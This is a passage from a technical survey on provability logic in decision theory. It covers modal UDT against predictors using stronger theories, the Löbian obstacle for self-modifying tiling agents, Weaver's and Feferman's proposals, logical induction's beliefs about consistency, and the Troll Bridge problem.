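| 4 | Empty | "If A()=1, then U()=1,000,000" | One box | $0 |
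| 5 and above | Empty | None | Both boxes, by default | $1,000 |

The values that stay the same from level 5 upwards describe what actually happens. PA+1 does not prove that either action leads to any particular payoff, so the agent takes both boxes by default and gets $1,000. If its default were to take one box, it would get nothing, because the box would still be empty.

For any n and m, replacing the agent's theory with PA+n and the predictor's with PA+m changes only the level at which the pattern settles. PA+1 was enough in the trusting game only because the agent's searches there had a length limit, so the predictor could trace the agent's run.

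### An agent that moves to a stronger theory at each search

An agent that uses the same theory for every search cannot prove in a later search that its earlier searches failed. Escalating modal UDT avoids this by using PA+1 for its first search, PA+2 for its second, and so on. Each theory proves that the earlier ones are consistent, which helps it prove that the earlier searches failed.

LaVictoire conjectured that a predictor with PA+m would suit this agent if m is larger than the number of searches. The conjecture concerned simple problems in which the payoff depends only on the agent's action and on which actions the predictor proves it will take. It had two parts:

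- If the agent takes an action, the predictor proves that it does.
- The agent takes the action that pays most when the prediction is correct.

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes both parts, using two problems with actions α and β. The payoffs depend on whether PA+100 proves that the agent takes β.

| Problem | Action | Payoff if PA+100 proves A()=β | Payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
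| First | α | 10 | 0 |
| First | β | 5 | 5 |
| Second | α | 0 | 10 |
| Second | β | 5 | 5 |

In both problems, the agent makes four searches and then takes β:

| Theory | Conditional sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PA+1 | If A()=α, then U()=10 | Fails, for a different reason in each problem |
| PA+2 | If A()=β, then U()=10 | Fails, because β pays 5 and the agent would make the theorem false by taking β |
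| PA+3 | If A()=α, then U()=5 | Fails, because α never pays 5 and the agent would make the theorem false by taking α |
| PA+4 | If A()=β, then U()=5 | Succeeds |

### The first problem: PA+100 fails to predict the agent

In the first problem, α yields 10 only if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β. If the search in PA+1 succeeded, the agent would take α. Since PA+1 is sound, α would then yield 10, so PA+100 would have proved the false sentence A()=β. But PA+100 is sound, so the search fails, and the agent takes β and gets 5.

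The predictor cannot prove A()=β. Suppose PA+100 is inconsistent. PA can verify the contradiction, so it proves that PA+100 proves every sentence, including A()=β. It follows in PA that α yields 10, so the agent's search in PA+1 succeeds and the agent takes α. PA+100 can formalize this argument, so it proves that if PA+100 is inconsistent, the agent takes α. If PA+100 also proved A()=β, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA+100 is consistent.

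The predictor therefore finds no proof of A()=β, although the agent takes β after only four searches, none of them in a theory stronger than PA+4. On the levels described above, the agent takes α up to level 101 and β from level 102 upwards, so PA+102 proves that this agent takes β. But if the predictor used PA+102, the payoff of α would depend on proofs in PA+102, and the same argument would apply to this new problem.

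### The second problem: a correct prediction and a worse payoff

In the second problem, α gives 10 if PA+100 does not prove that the agent takes β. If PA+1 proved that α gives 10, the agent would take α, and PA+1 could prove that it does. PA+1 would then prove that the payoff is 10, and therefore that PA+100 does not prove A()=β. This would prove Con(PA+100), which PA+1 cannot do. The search in PA+1 therefore fails, and the agent takes β and gets 5.

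This time PA+100 proves A()=β, so the prediction is correct. But a program that always takes α gets 10, because PA+100 proves that it takes α and, being consistent, does not prove that it takes β. α is the best action given a correct prediction, so the second part of the conjecture is false too.

The agent could avoid this failure by using PA+101 in its first search. Its theory would then contain Con(PA+100), so it would take α and get 10. Again, a predictor with a stronger theory could recreate the problem.

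*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests giving the predictor PA+Π1, the theory from the last section. PA+Π1 has an axiom for each of the agent's failed searches, so it proves what the agent does, however strong the theories PA+n used in those searches are. But no computer can list its axioms.

### How many axioms to add

One axiom, Con(T), is enough for an agent that provably halts, provided that the predictor can search all proofs in T and the agent can find a proof of each payoff within its own limit.

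For a fair modal problem, we can replace the letters for actions in the payoff formulas with "true" or "false", then count the different parts that begin with □. If there are k of them, PA+k is enough. In the problem that depended on Con(PA), the only such part was □(0 = 1), so one axiom was enough. A larger number is also safe, since PA+n is sound for every n if PA is.

No such count exists for problems that depend on proofs about the agent. We can fill in the levels for a particular agent and predictor to see what the agent does once the pattern stops changing. If strengthening the theories only moves the pattern to higher levels, as in Newcomb's problem with unlimited searches, no finite number of consistency axioms helps.

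Barasz and colleagues use a program called WaitFairBot to show that no fixed number of consistency axioms is enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma either. For each K, a version of WaitFairBot cooperates only if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. PA+K is consistent, so this version does cooperate with suitable opponents, but an opponent needs Con(PA+K) to prove that it will. FairBot and PrudentBot look for their proof of cooperation in PA, so they defect. A FairBot that searched in PA+(K+1) would achieve mutual cooperation with the version for K, but not with the version for K+1. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

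## Trusting a system as strong as one's own

All of these repairs give one program axioms that the other lacks. If the agent and the predictor use the same theory, there is no such difference, and adding an axiom to both only makes their shared theory stronger.

Suppose LaVictoire's agent searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols, and the predictor searches ZFC proofs of any length. One payoff is still easy to prove. If the agent takes one box, ZFC can check the finished run, so the predictor fills the box. ZFC therefore has a short proof of "if A()=1, then U()=1,000,000". To prove "if A()=2, then U()=1,000", however, the agent needs this instance of ZFC's own reflection principle:

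□_ZFC(A()=1) → A()=1

If this had a proof much shorter than N, the steps of Löb's theorem would turn it into a short proof that A()=1, and therefore that the box is full. The agent's first search would then find a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If the agent acted on that proof, ZFC would prove both A()=1 and A()=2.

LaVictoire's agent can do without this conditional because it acts on the highest payoff it can prove, even if it can't prove a payoff for the other action. It first searches for a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and this search fails. If it succeeded, the agent would take both boxes, so ZFC would prove A()=2 and would also prove that ZFC proves A()=1. ZFC would then prove its own inconsistency, which is impossible if ZFC+Con(ZFC) is consistent. After the first search fails, the agent finds the proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and gets the million. Slepnev's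 agent needs a proved payoff for every action, so it may be unable to compare its actions.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that hands its work to another program cannot avoid the missing conditional so easily. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so the design repeats like a tile.

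Suppose an agent takes an action only if its theory S proves that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses S.

1. From the successor's code, the agent proves that if the successor takes action b, then S proves that b is safe.
2. Before it builds the successor, the agent must prove that if the successor takes action b, then b is safe.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs "if S proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
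4. By Löb's theorem, S proves this only if it already proves that b is safe.

Without some other way to establish safety, the agent can approve a successor only after checking each of its possible actions. This defeats the purpose of building a successor that can work out things the agent has not. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) attributes to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff the "Vingean principle", that a theory of trust must allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do. The paper also treats a single agent at different times as a series of agents. An agent that postpones a decision until tomorrow relies on proofs it will find tomorrow, so it faces the same obstacle.

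The agent can approve a successor with a weaker theory that S proves sound. That successor needs a still weaker theory for its own successor, and so on. If we strengthen PA five times, each time adding reflection for the theory built so far, an agent with the resulting theory can have five generations of descendants that use at least PA. If "safe" means that some mechanical test succeeds at every later time, the claim that a successor is safe is a universal sentence, and the agent only needs to prove the successor's theory consistent. PA+5 then also works, but each generation still has one axiom fewer than the one before.

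An infinite sequence in which each theory proves the next one sound would never run out of theories. But every theory in Albert Visser's sequence, described earlier, proves something false, so the agent would start from a theory known to be unsound.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also describes a method called parametric polymorphism, in which the theory stays the same from one generation to the next. Let P be PA plus a new constant κ, which stands for an unspecified number, and, for each sentence φ, the axiom that if κ > 0 and P proves φ, then φ holds with κ−1 in place of κ. If PA is sound, these axioms are true whichever number κ stands for, by induction on κ. When κ is 0, they are true because the condition κ > 0 is false. If all the theorems of P are true when κ is n, then the axioms, and therefore the theorems, are true when κ is n+1.

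Suppose each agent acts only if P proves that the world will be safe for the next κ steps, and its successor takes over after one step. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the new axiom lets the agent conclude from the successor's proof that the world will be safe for κ−1 steps after the handover. The agent separately proves that its own step is safe, which makes κ steps in total. It can therefore approve a successor that uses exactly the same theory and rule. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because P does not prove κ > 0.

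However, each agent proves safety only for κ steps. An observer who knows that P's theorems are true for every value of κ can conclude that the whole line of agents is safe forever, but the agents cannot draw this conclusion within P. The result also depends on what the agents can prove about their environment. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) reports that Fallenstein and Soares had found proof-based agents that tile in any environment with certain provable properties, and shows that causal graphs with a particular structure have those properties.

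### The thesis advisors

The obstacle also arises when an agent finds another reasoner instead of building one. In *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, Fallenstein imagines an AI that uses PA and comes across an automated theorem prover that also uses PA and displays a lemma the AI could use. The AI can establish that the prover works correctly, and hence that PA proves the lemma. But it cannot conclude from this in PA that the lemma is true.

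Fallenstein tells a story to explain why some caution is necessary, even if this much looks excessive. A young mathematician announces a surprising theorem. When asked for a proof, she says she heard it from her thesis advisor, who reasons exactly as she does and accepts only what she has proved. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, who had heard it from his. In the story, human history has no beginning, so the chain of advisors goes back for ever. Each checked that the previous one was reliable, but nobody ever proved the theorem.

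A reader of the post suggested a version with only one reasoner. An AI knows on Saturday that X is true because it remembers knowing this on Friday, and it knew on Friday because it had known on Thursday.

This cannot happen with PA, because Löb's theorem prevents each advisor from accepting a theorem merely because a colleague with the same theory has proved it. If all the advisors instead used a theory that takes every instance of its own reflection principle as an axiom, they could accept 0 = 1 in the same way. Fallenstein points out that one could turn the story into a formal proof that such a theory is inconsistent, which we already know from Löb's theorem.

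Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that the chain requires an infinite past, and that infinite worlds cause many other problems. But PA and ZFC can describe infinite chains whether or not any exist, so a rule of trust that fails in the story could lead to an inconsistent theory even in a finite world.

Fallenstein concludes that something must decrease along the chain, and that whoever is at the point where it reaches zero must have proved the theorem directly. In a chain of ever weaker theories, the strength of the theories decreases. Fallenstein was fairly sure, but had no proof, that such a chain must end if the theories are sound. The results on infinite sequences described earlier show that a computable chain of sound theories can go on forever if each theory has to prove only that the next is consistent, but must end if each has to prove that the next is 2-consistent. The mathematician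 in the story claims to have established by induction that every advisor checked the previous one, but PA cannot prove the corresponding claim about any infinite chain of consistency proofs.

### Acting on what is provably provable

At a workshop in December 2013, Fallenstein and others discussed a proposal by the mathematician Nik Weaver that lets a different quantity decrease. The agent keeps PA as its theory but acts on more of what PA proves. It may take action X if PA proves any of the following:

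- X is safe.
- PA proves that X is safe.
- PA proves that PA proves that X is safe.

The list continues without end. Write □ⁿφ for φ preceded by n boxes. Suppose the theorem prover displays a lemma L, and PA proves that L implies that X is safe. By D1, PA also proves that this implication is provable. The AI has proved □L, so by D2 it can prove □(X is safe), and it takes the action. If the prover has established only □L, the AI proves □□(X is safe) and acts on that.

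The proposal does not change which actions PA can justify. If PA is sound and proves □φ, then PA also proves φ, so everything the agent acts on has an ordinary proof, though the agent does not have to find it.

The same method works for some successors. Suppose a successor is certain to halt and takes action b only after finding a PA proof that b is safe. If it takes b, then PA proves that b is safe. If it doesn't take b, then PA proves that it doesn't, because its run is finite. In both cases, PA proves "if the successor takes b, then b is safe". The agent can carry out this argument in PA for each of finitely many actions, so it establishes that PA proves the successor safe, which is enough under Weaver's rule.

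If a successor also acts on statements with boxes in front, the agent's proof needs more boxes. An agent with a limit of n boxes can therefore approve a successor with a limit of n−1. Both agents use PA, and only the limit on boxes decreases.

Suppose the theorem prover itself follows Weaver's rule and displays L whenever PA proves □ⁿL for some n. If it also displays n, the AI can use the lemma. A prover that learned L from another displaying the number 1,584 must display at least 1,585, so some prover at most 1,585 links up the chain has proved the lemma directly. But if the prover does not display n, the AI can prove only "for some n, □ⁿL", and Weaver's rule does not allow it to act on that.

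To remove the difficulty within PA, we would need a fixed number k for which PA proves "if □ⁿL for some n, then □ᵏL". No such k works for every sentence L. Let L be 0 = 1. Then □L means that PA is inconsistent, □□L means that PA+1 is inconsistent, and □ᵏL means that PA+(k−1) is inconsistent. The conditional would imply that if PA+(k−1) is consistent, so is PA+k. But PA+k proves that PA+(k−1) is consistent, so it would prove its own consistency.

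In response to the proposal, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein both pointed out that an agent following Weaver's rule still does not trust another agent following the same rule. Fallenstein came to see this behaviour as partly correct, because the endless chain of advisors would supply an unknown number.

Weaver did not think the simple rule was sufficient either. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) makes a more elaborate proposal, which replaces proof in a formal system with assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. Weaver leaves out the axiom "if φ is assertible, then φ", although it seems obvious. *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025) explains that the usual argument for this axiom is circular. We believe that a perfect justification never supports a falsehood,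 and then use this belief in arguments that we count as perfect justifications. Instead of the axiom, the 2025 system has a rule that lets us infer φ once the system has established that φ is assertible. It also uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. Together, these changes block the elementary paradoxes, but the system covers only sentences about assertibility, truth and meaningfulness. It would need to cover much more before it could help an agent choose.

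### Theories that prove themselves consistent

Gödel's second theorem does not apply if we change what counts as a proof. Visser (1989), in *Peano's Smart Children*, studied systems that correct themselves when a contradiction arises. If PA is consistent, they have the same theorems as PA. PA proves that these systems are consistent.

Some of them develop Rosser's idea, described earlier, that a proof counts only if no smaller proof establishes the opposite. Visser explains that PA then cannot prove that the theorems of such systems are closed under all the axioms and rules of predicate logic. In a version by Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna, PA does prove that if φ → ψ and φ both have proofs that count, then so does ψ, but it still cannot prove closure under predicate logic as a whole.

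PA can prove that the theorems of a system devised by Solomon Feferman are closed under all of predicate logic. The system lists the axioms of PA in order and counts a proof only if all the axioms up to the last one it uses are consistent together. Visser also describes the system as a procedure that writes down the proofs of PA one after another. If it reaches a proof of a contradiction, it finds the last axiom on the list that the proof uses, and crosses out every proof that depends on that axiom or a later one. The proofs that count are the stable ones, which are never crossed out.

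Let △φ mean that φ has a stable proof. PA proves △φ for each of its theorems φ. It also proves △(φ → ψ) → (△φ → △ψ), ¬△(0 = 1), and φ → △φ for every existential sentence φ. Suppose PA proves that the agent halts and returns 1 or 2, and a predictor with Feferman's system fills the box if △(A()=1). Then these facts are enough for an agent that uses PA to show that the predictor is accurate.

1. If A()=1, then △(A()=1), because A()=1 is existential.
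2. If A()=2, then △(A()=2) for the same reason, and so △(A()≠1).
3. If △(A()=1) were also true, then △(0 = 1) would follow, which is impossible.
4. So △(A()=1) if and only if A()=1.

The agent has thus proved, with no extra axiom, that its predictor is accurate, although the predictor's theorems are in fact the same as the agent's. Löb's theorem does not prevent this because △ does not satisfy the third derivability condition, which requires PA to prove △φ → △△φ for every φ.

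To know that a proof of A()=1 is stable, the predictor must know that a finite list of axioms is consistent, which no finite search can establish directly. An ordinary program that filled the box as soon as it found a proof might later have to cross that proof out. A predictor with a halting oracle can check in one step whether the axioms are consistent. Visser adds that, for any given proof, someone who knows the theorems of PA but not that PA is consistent knows that the proof is stable, but does not know that all proofs are.

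Dan Willard instead weakened arithmetic until a theory could consistently include an axiom of its own consistency. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (Willard, 2018) reviews 25 years of this work. The axiom means "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms, including this one". The diagonal lemma makes such an axiom easy to write down, but adding one to PA would make the resulting theory inconsistent.

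Willard found two ways to keep the theory consistent:

- The theory may use ordinary deduction, but it cannot prove that every number has a successor.
- The theory may prove that every number has a successor and that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two have a product. Its axiom of consistency then covers only proofs by the method of semantic tableaux, which does not include modus ponens, the rule that takes us from φ and φ → ψ to ψ.

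There is little room for improvement. Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay proved that no theory can prove its own consistency under ordinary deduction if it proves that every number has a successor and has the usual laws for addition and multiplication. If the theory also proves that any two numbers have a product, it cannot prove even its consistency under tableau deduction.

Willard's theories can still prove versions of all of PA's universal theorems in a slightly different language. They lack short proofs that enormous numbers such as 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ exist, but Willard argues that engineers rarely need these.

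The loss is more serious for an agent that reasons about proofs. To show that the predictor fills the box when A()=1, the agent's theory must prove that any finished run of A can be turned into a proof. The proof's code number is usually far larger than the run's. A theory that cannot prove that products exist has no evident way to show that such a large number exists. The agent would therefore have a guarantee of consistency without the other half of the equivalence it needs. A guarantee for tableaux also doesn't cover the theorem prover case, where the AI has to combine a lemma with an implication by modus ponens.

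### Logics that avoid Löb's theorem

Feferman's system avoids Löb's theorem by giving up a derivability condition. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) proposes doing the same in logics of knowledge and belief, where Kφ means that the agent knows φ and Bφ means that it believes φ. The standard logics assume or imply that if an agent knows φ, it also knows that it knows φ, which has the same form as D3. They also assume that whatever the agent knows is true (Kφ → φ). If the agent can form self-referential sentences, then by Löb's theorem it knows everything, including contradictions.

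Ahrenbach drops the first assumption for both knowledge and belief but keeps Kφ → φ. In this logic, knowledge implies belief, beliefs are consistent, and the agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it doesn't know φ. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem does not follow from these assumptions.

However, a simpler paradox remains. The logic keeps the rule that the agent knows every theorem, and Ahrenbach insists that the agent be able to reason about self-referential sentences. Let φ be equivalent to "the agent does not know φ".

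1. Suppose Kφ. Then φ is true, so the agent does not know φ, which is a contradiction.
2. So the logic proves that the agent does not know φ. This is equivalent to φ, so the logic also proves φ.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so Kφ, which contradicts step 2.

This argument uses neither Löb's theorem nor the assumption that Ahrenbach dropped. Ahrenbach's counterexamples to Löb's theorem are small models that do not include such a sentence, and no model of the usual kind could include it while keeping Kφ → φ. The rules for belief are safer because they do not include Bφ → φ. Feferman's △ satisfies the basic rules: distribution, consistency and the rule that the agent believes every theorem. Arithmetic also contains many self-referential sentences about △.

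Another response is that trusting S does not require a proof that S is sound. Any agent that acts on what S proves already relies on S without such a proof. It could extend the same reliance to proofs in S that other programs find, as people do when they accept a theorem from a colleague whose methods they share.

However, this belief matters only if it changes what the agent does. If the agent treats φ as true whenever it can show that S proves φ, and also uses this principle in planning, it behaves like an agent whose theory is S plus reflection for S. This theory is sound if S is, and it lets the agent trust programs that use S, but not programs that also have the added belief, such as a copy of itself. If the belief is instead "S together with this belief is sound", the agent's theory again includes its own reflection principle and is inconsistent. Keeping the belief out of the agent's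 reasoning avoids both problems, but then the agent refuses to build the successor, as before.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

An outside observer can believe that a system is sound without causing any contradiction, and so can know something that the system itself cannot establish. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, turn this into a theorem about AI systems that may answer a question or abstain. They define three properties:

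- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct.
- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system can solve it too, with some probability above zero.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning. One task they consider is to decide whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it halts on every input. Let V be the system. It answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". Their proof constructs a program G, which takes as input a program P and a trace t, a record of a run:

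```
G(P, t):
    if t is not a correct trace of V examining P, stop
    if t does not end with "well-behaved", stop
    if (P, t) is not a valid input for P, stop
    run P on (P, t) and return a different result
```

If V is accurate, G halts on every input. The three checks always finish, and G reaches the last line only if V has classified P as well-behaved, in which case P halts. Anyone who trusts V can therefore conclude that G is well-behaved.

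But V can never conclude that G is well-behaved. Suppose some run of V did, and let t be the trace of that run. Given G and t as input, G would run itself on that same input and return a different result. Since V is accurate, G halts, so it would have to return two different results on one input, which is impossible. The argument covers every possible run, so even if V makes random choices, it has zero probability of reaching this conclusion.

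People can prove that G is well-behaved only because they assume that V is accurate, and any program that took V's accuracy as an axiom could do the same. If V is not accurate, their proof has a false premise. PA+1 is related to PA in much the same way. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they do not mean to revive John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human mathematicians can do what no machine can. They also consider training a new version of V to recognize G. The new version would handle G, but one could build another program of the same type that it fails to recognize, as with the evil problems for modal UDT.

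The same conflict appears when time is limited. A program can run V to predict whether the program itself will halt within T steps, and halt only if V outputs "no". If V is accurate, the program does not halt within T steps, and the proof of this stays short however large T is. But if V output "no" in far fewer than T steps, the program would halt within T steps and V would be wrong. An accurate V that runs for fewer than about T steps must therefore abstain. Panigrahy and Sharan use this to construct graphs of size T in which V needs nearly T steps to determine that one point cannot be reached from another, although people who trust V have a short proof.

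They also relax the requirement that V never make a mistake. Suppose V always halts but only has to be calibrated, meaning that if it answers "halts" with some probability above zero, the program halts with a probability within 0.25 of that. There is still a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but V always abstains on it.

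## Believing in consistency by degrees

An agent that cannot prove its predictor's theory consistent may still think the theory is very likely consistent. Replacing proof with probability also removes the Löbian obstacle in its original form. In *Probabilistic Löb theorem* (2013), Stuart Armstrong replaced "φ is provable" in Löb's theorem with "φ has probability at least p", for some p above 0, and found that the theorem fails. For example, a theory of probability can prove, without contradiction, that 0 = 1 has probability 0. It then proves "if 0 = 1 has probability at least p, then 0 = 1", because it can disprove the first half, but it does not prove 0 = 1.

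Löb's proof fails at the step from □ψ to □□ψ. If a reasoner gives ψ a probability of exactly 0.9, it can be certain that this probability is above 0.899, but not, in general, that it is at least 0.9. The sentence ψ contains the exact threshold, so the next line of the proof no longer follows.

This removes an objection but does not supply a working agent. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong gave no positive result about agents that approve their successors. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post from the same year, discusses a theory that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. According to the post, the obstacle would remain until somebody found a computable version of the theory and showed how a self-modifying agent could use it. In 2016, researchers presented a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about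 those probabilities.

### A market in sentences

A reasoner that obeys the ordinary laws of probability must already be certain of every mathematical theorem. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and the laws of probability make it at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a weaker standard that treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement φ pays $1 if φ is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent.

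- A slow deductive process outputs theorems. By day n it might have output every theorem of PA with a proof of up to n characters.
- Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every sentence and must buy and sell at that price.
- A trader is a strategy that looks at the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell. Its computing time on day n may grow only as a fixed power of n.
- To value a trader's holdings on day n, we consider every way of marking sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes the theorems output so far true. The trader exploits the market if the resulting values have no upper limit over time but never fall below some fixed loss.

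The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits its prices. Suppose it prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader that buys one share a day risks 50 cents a day until the theorem appears, then gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. If PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither sentence alone, ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" appears, the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining marking.

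A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise a trader could always profit from a sentence such as "my price is below 50 cents" by buying it at any price below 50 cents and selling it at any other price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* combines more and more traders into one and, each day, finds prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain. Such an algorithm exists for every deductive process.

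### What the reasoner believes about consistency

Suppose a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, whose proofs may be enormous. A logical inductor's probability for φₙ on day n then approaches 1 as n grows. If the price of φₙ were below 99 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof to appear, collect $1 and start again. It would gain at least a cent each time and never have more than a dollar at risk.

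The bounded consistency statements Con(T, n) form sequences of this kind, since PA proves each of them if T is consistent. So for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the reasoner's probability for Con(T, f(n)) on day n approaches 1. This holds whether T is the reasoner's own theory or a stronger one. For example, if ZFC is consistent, a reasoner whose deductive process outputs only theorems of PA comes to expect no contradiction in ZFC within any computable bound. Unlike the proof-based agent in PA, a logical inductor does not have to find the very long proofs of these statements.

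A reasoner could easily get these results by assuming every theory consistent until it saw a contradiction, but a logical inductor also learns to recognize inconsistent theories. If a program quickly writes out a sequence of inconsistent theories, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being consistent approaches 0 as n grows, even if that theory's shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then.

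The probability of the unbounded statement Con(PA) converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. If its price fell towards 0, a trader with $1 could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The trader could never lose more than $1, but its possible gain would have no limit, because PA never refutes Con(PA) and so some marking would always make every share pay. The same strategy applied to ¬Con(PA), which PA never refutes either, keeps the price of Con(PA) from converging to $1.

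The reasoner thus becomes nearly certain that PA has no contradiction within each bound, but still gives some probability to PA+¬Con(PA), the consistent theory with a false axiom. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a theorem of Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable process can approach beliefs that are at least weakly consistent, avoid extreme probabilities for sentences with no proof or disproof, and also meet a condition one might want here, certainty about a general statement once every instance is confirmed.

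Although the reasoner still has some doubt about Con(PA), it can adopt Con(PA) as an axiom without starting again, because conditioning its probabilities on Con(PA) gives a logical inductor for PA+1. If PA is sound, the reasoner also gives some fixed positive probability to the consistency axioms of PA+1, PA+2 and so on all being true together.

The approach also gives a weak form of trust in one's own later conclusions, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compares with □φ → φ. Roughly, given that its later probability for φ exceeds p, the reasoner now assigns φ a probability of at least p. This holds, with an error that shrinks over time, if "exceeds p" is replaced by a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above p. With the sharp condition, the principle fails for a sentence equivalent to "my later probability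 for this sentence is below p", because learning that the probability exceeds p shows that the sentence is false. The reasoner's probability for that sentence approaches p so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side of p it will fall on.

### What an agent can do with these probabilities

Take again an agent that is certain to halt and a predictor that searches all proofs in T. One-boxing pays $1,000,000. Two-boxing pays $1,000 if T is consistent and $1,001,000 if it is not. Let q be the probability that T is consistent, given that the agent takes both boxes. The expected payoff of two-boxing is then

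1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q.

This is less than $1,000,000 whenever q is above 0.001. The agent can therefore take one box without a proof of Con(T), even if it thinks T is probably inconsistent.

If the predictor searches only proofs up to some length, bounded consistency is enough, and a logical inductor eventually assigns bounded consistency a probability close to 1. If the search is unlimited, the agent needs a probability for Con(T). When T is consistent, the logical induction theorems guarantee that this probability has a limit above 0, but not that the limit is above 0.001.

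They guarantee even less about a single decision. If we set every price to zero on day 23, the sequence of prices still meets the criterion, which constrains only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues stress that their algorithm does not make decisions, and that it is unclear whether the algorithm assigns sensible probabilities to what would follow if a false statement were true. Probabilities also don't help in "agent simulates predictor", where the agent still works out whether the box is full before it chooses.

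The probability we use for q also has to be conditional on two-boxing, and an agent's choice may be evidence about its theory or its predictor's. The Troll Bridge problem shows how extreme that conditional probability can become.

### Troll Bridge

An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worse than a safe crossing but better than an explosion. In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski presents the problem and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. In the version for proof-based agents, the payoffs are:

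```
U():
    if the agent crosses and PA proves 0 = 1, return -10
    if the agent crosses and PA does not prove 0 = 1, return 10
    if the agent stays off the bridge, return 0
```

Suppose the agent works like modal UDT, with PA as its own theory. It looks for proofs that crossing yields 10, that staying off yields 10, that crossing yields 0, and that staying off yields 0, in that order. The last proof follows directly from the code of U, so the agent never looks for a proof that crossing yields −10.

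Let C be "the agent crosses", and let B be the conditional "C → U()=−10". We reason in PA, starting from two assumptions.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B | assumption |
| 2 | C | assumption |
| 3 | □(C → U()=10) or □(C → U()=0) | from 2, since the agent crosses only on finding one of these proofs |
| 4 | □¬C | from 1 and 3, since U returns only one number |
| 5 | □(C → U()=10) | from 4, since a refuted sentence implies anything |
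| 6 | □□(C → U()=10) | from 5 by D3 |
| 7 | □C | from 6, since the agent crosses if its first search succeeds |
| 8 | □(0 = 1) | from 4 and 7 |
| 9 | U()=−10 | from 2 and 8, by the code of U |
| 10 | □B → B | from 1 to 9, with both assumptions dropped |
| 11 | B | from 10 by Löb's theorem |

PA therefore proves that crossing yields −10. If PA is sound, the agent's first three searches fail, because acting on any proof they found would make a theorem of PA false. The agent stays off the bridge and gets 0, although a program that always crosses gets 10.

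Demski's informal version applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. The table avoids the problem by making crossing part of the sentence B. Evaluating the agent on the levels introduced earlier gives the same answer, that it crosses only at level 0, where PA is inconsistent.

An agent that uses PA+1 crosses this bridge safely, because it can prove Con(PA). But a troll that tests the consistency of PA+1 instead would stop that agent in the same way.

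The agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up looks wrong to Demski, though he does not object to its caution. An agent that acts only on proof cannot show that the bridge is safe, since that would require proving its own theory consistent. But it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and its reasoning treats the consistency of PA as something that its choice could affect.

The problem resembles one in which a gene causes both a fatal disease and a taste for scholarship. An inconsistent theory would lead the agent to cross and would also cause the explosion, so the agent avoids crossing as though not crossing could make its theory consistent. Demski suggests that proof-based agents share this behaviour with agents that follow evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by its expected payoff given that the agent takes it. Both kinds of agent add the action to what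 they already know and work out what follows.

One commenter objected that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as its default action. The order of the searches also matters. Suppose the agent first looks for a proof that staying off yields 10. If PA were inconsistent, this search would succeed and the agent would stay off. PA can prove this conditional, so it also proves that crossing implies Con(PA) and therefore yields 10. The agent then crosses safely.

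Demski replies that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on such a detail, and that the troll can change its rule to match. Against the reordered agent, the troll can blow up the bridge if PA+1 is inconsistent. This agent crosses only at level 1, where PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. PA therefore proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent again doesn't cross.

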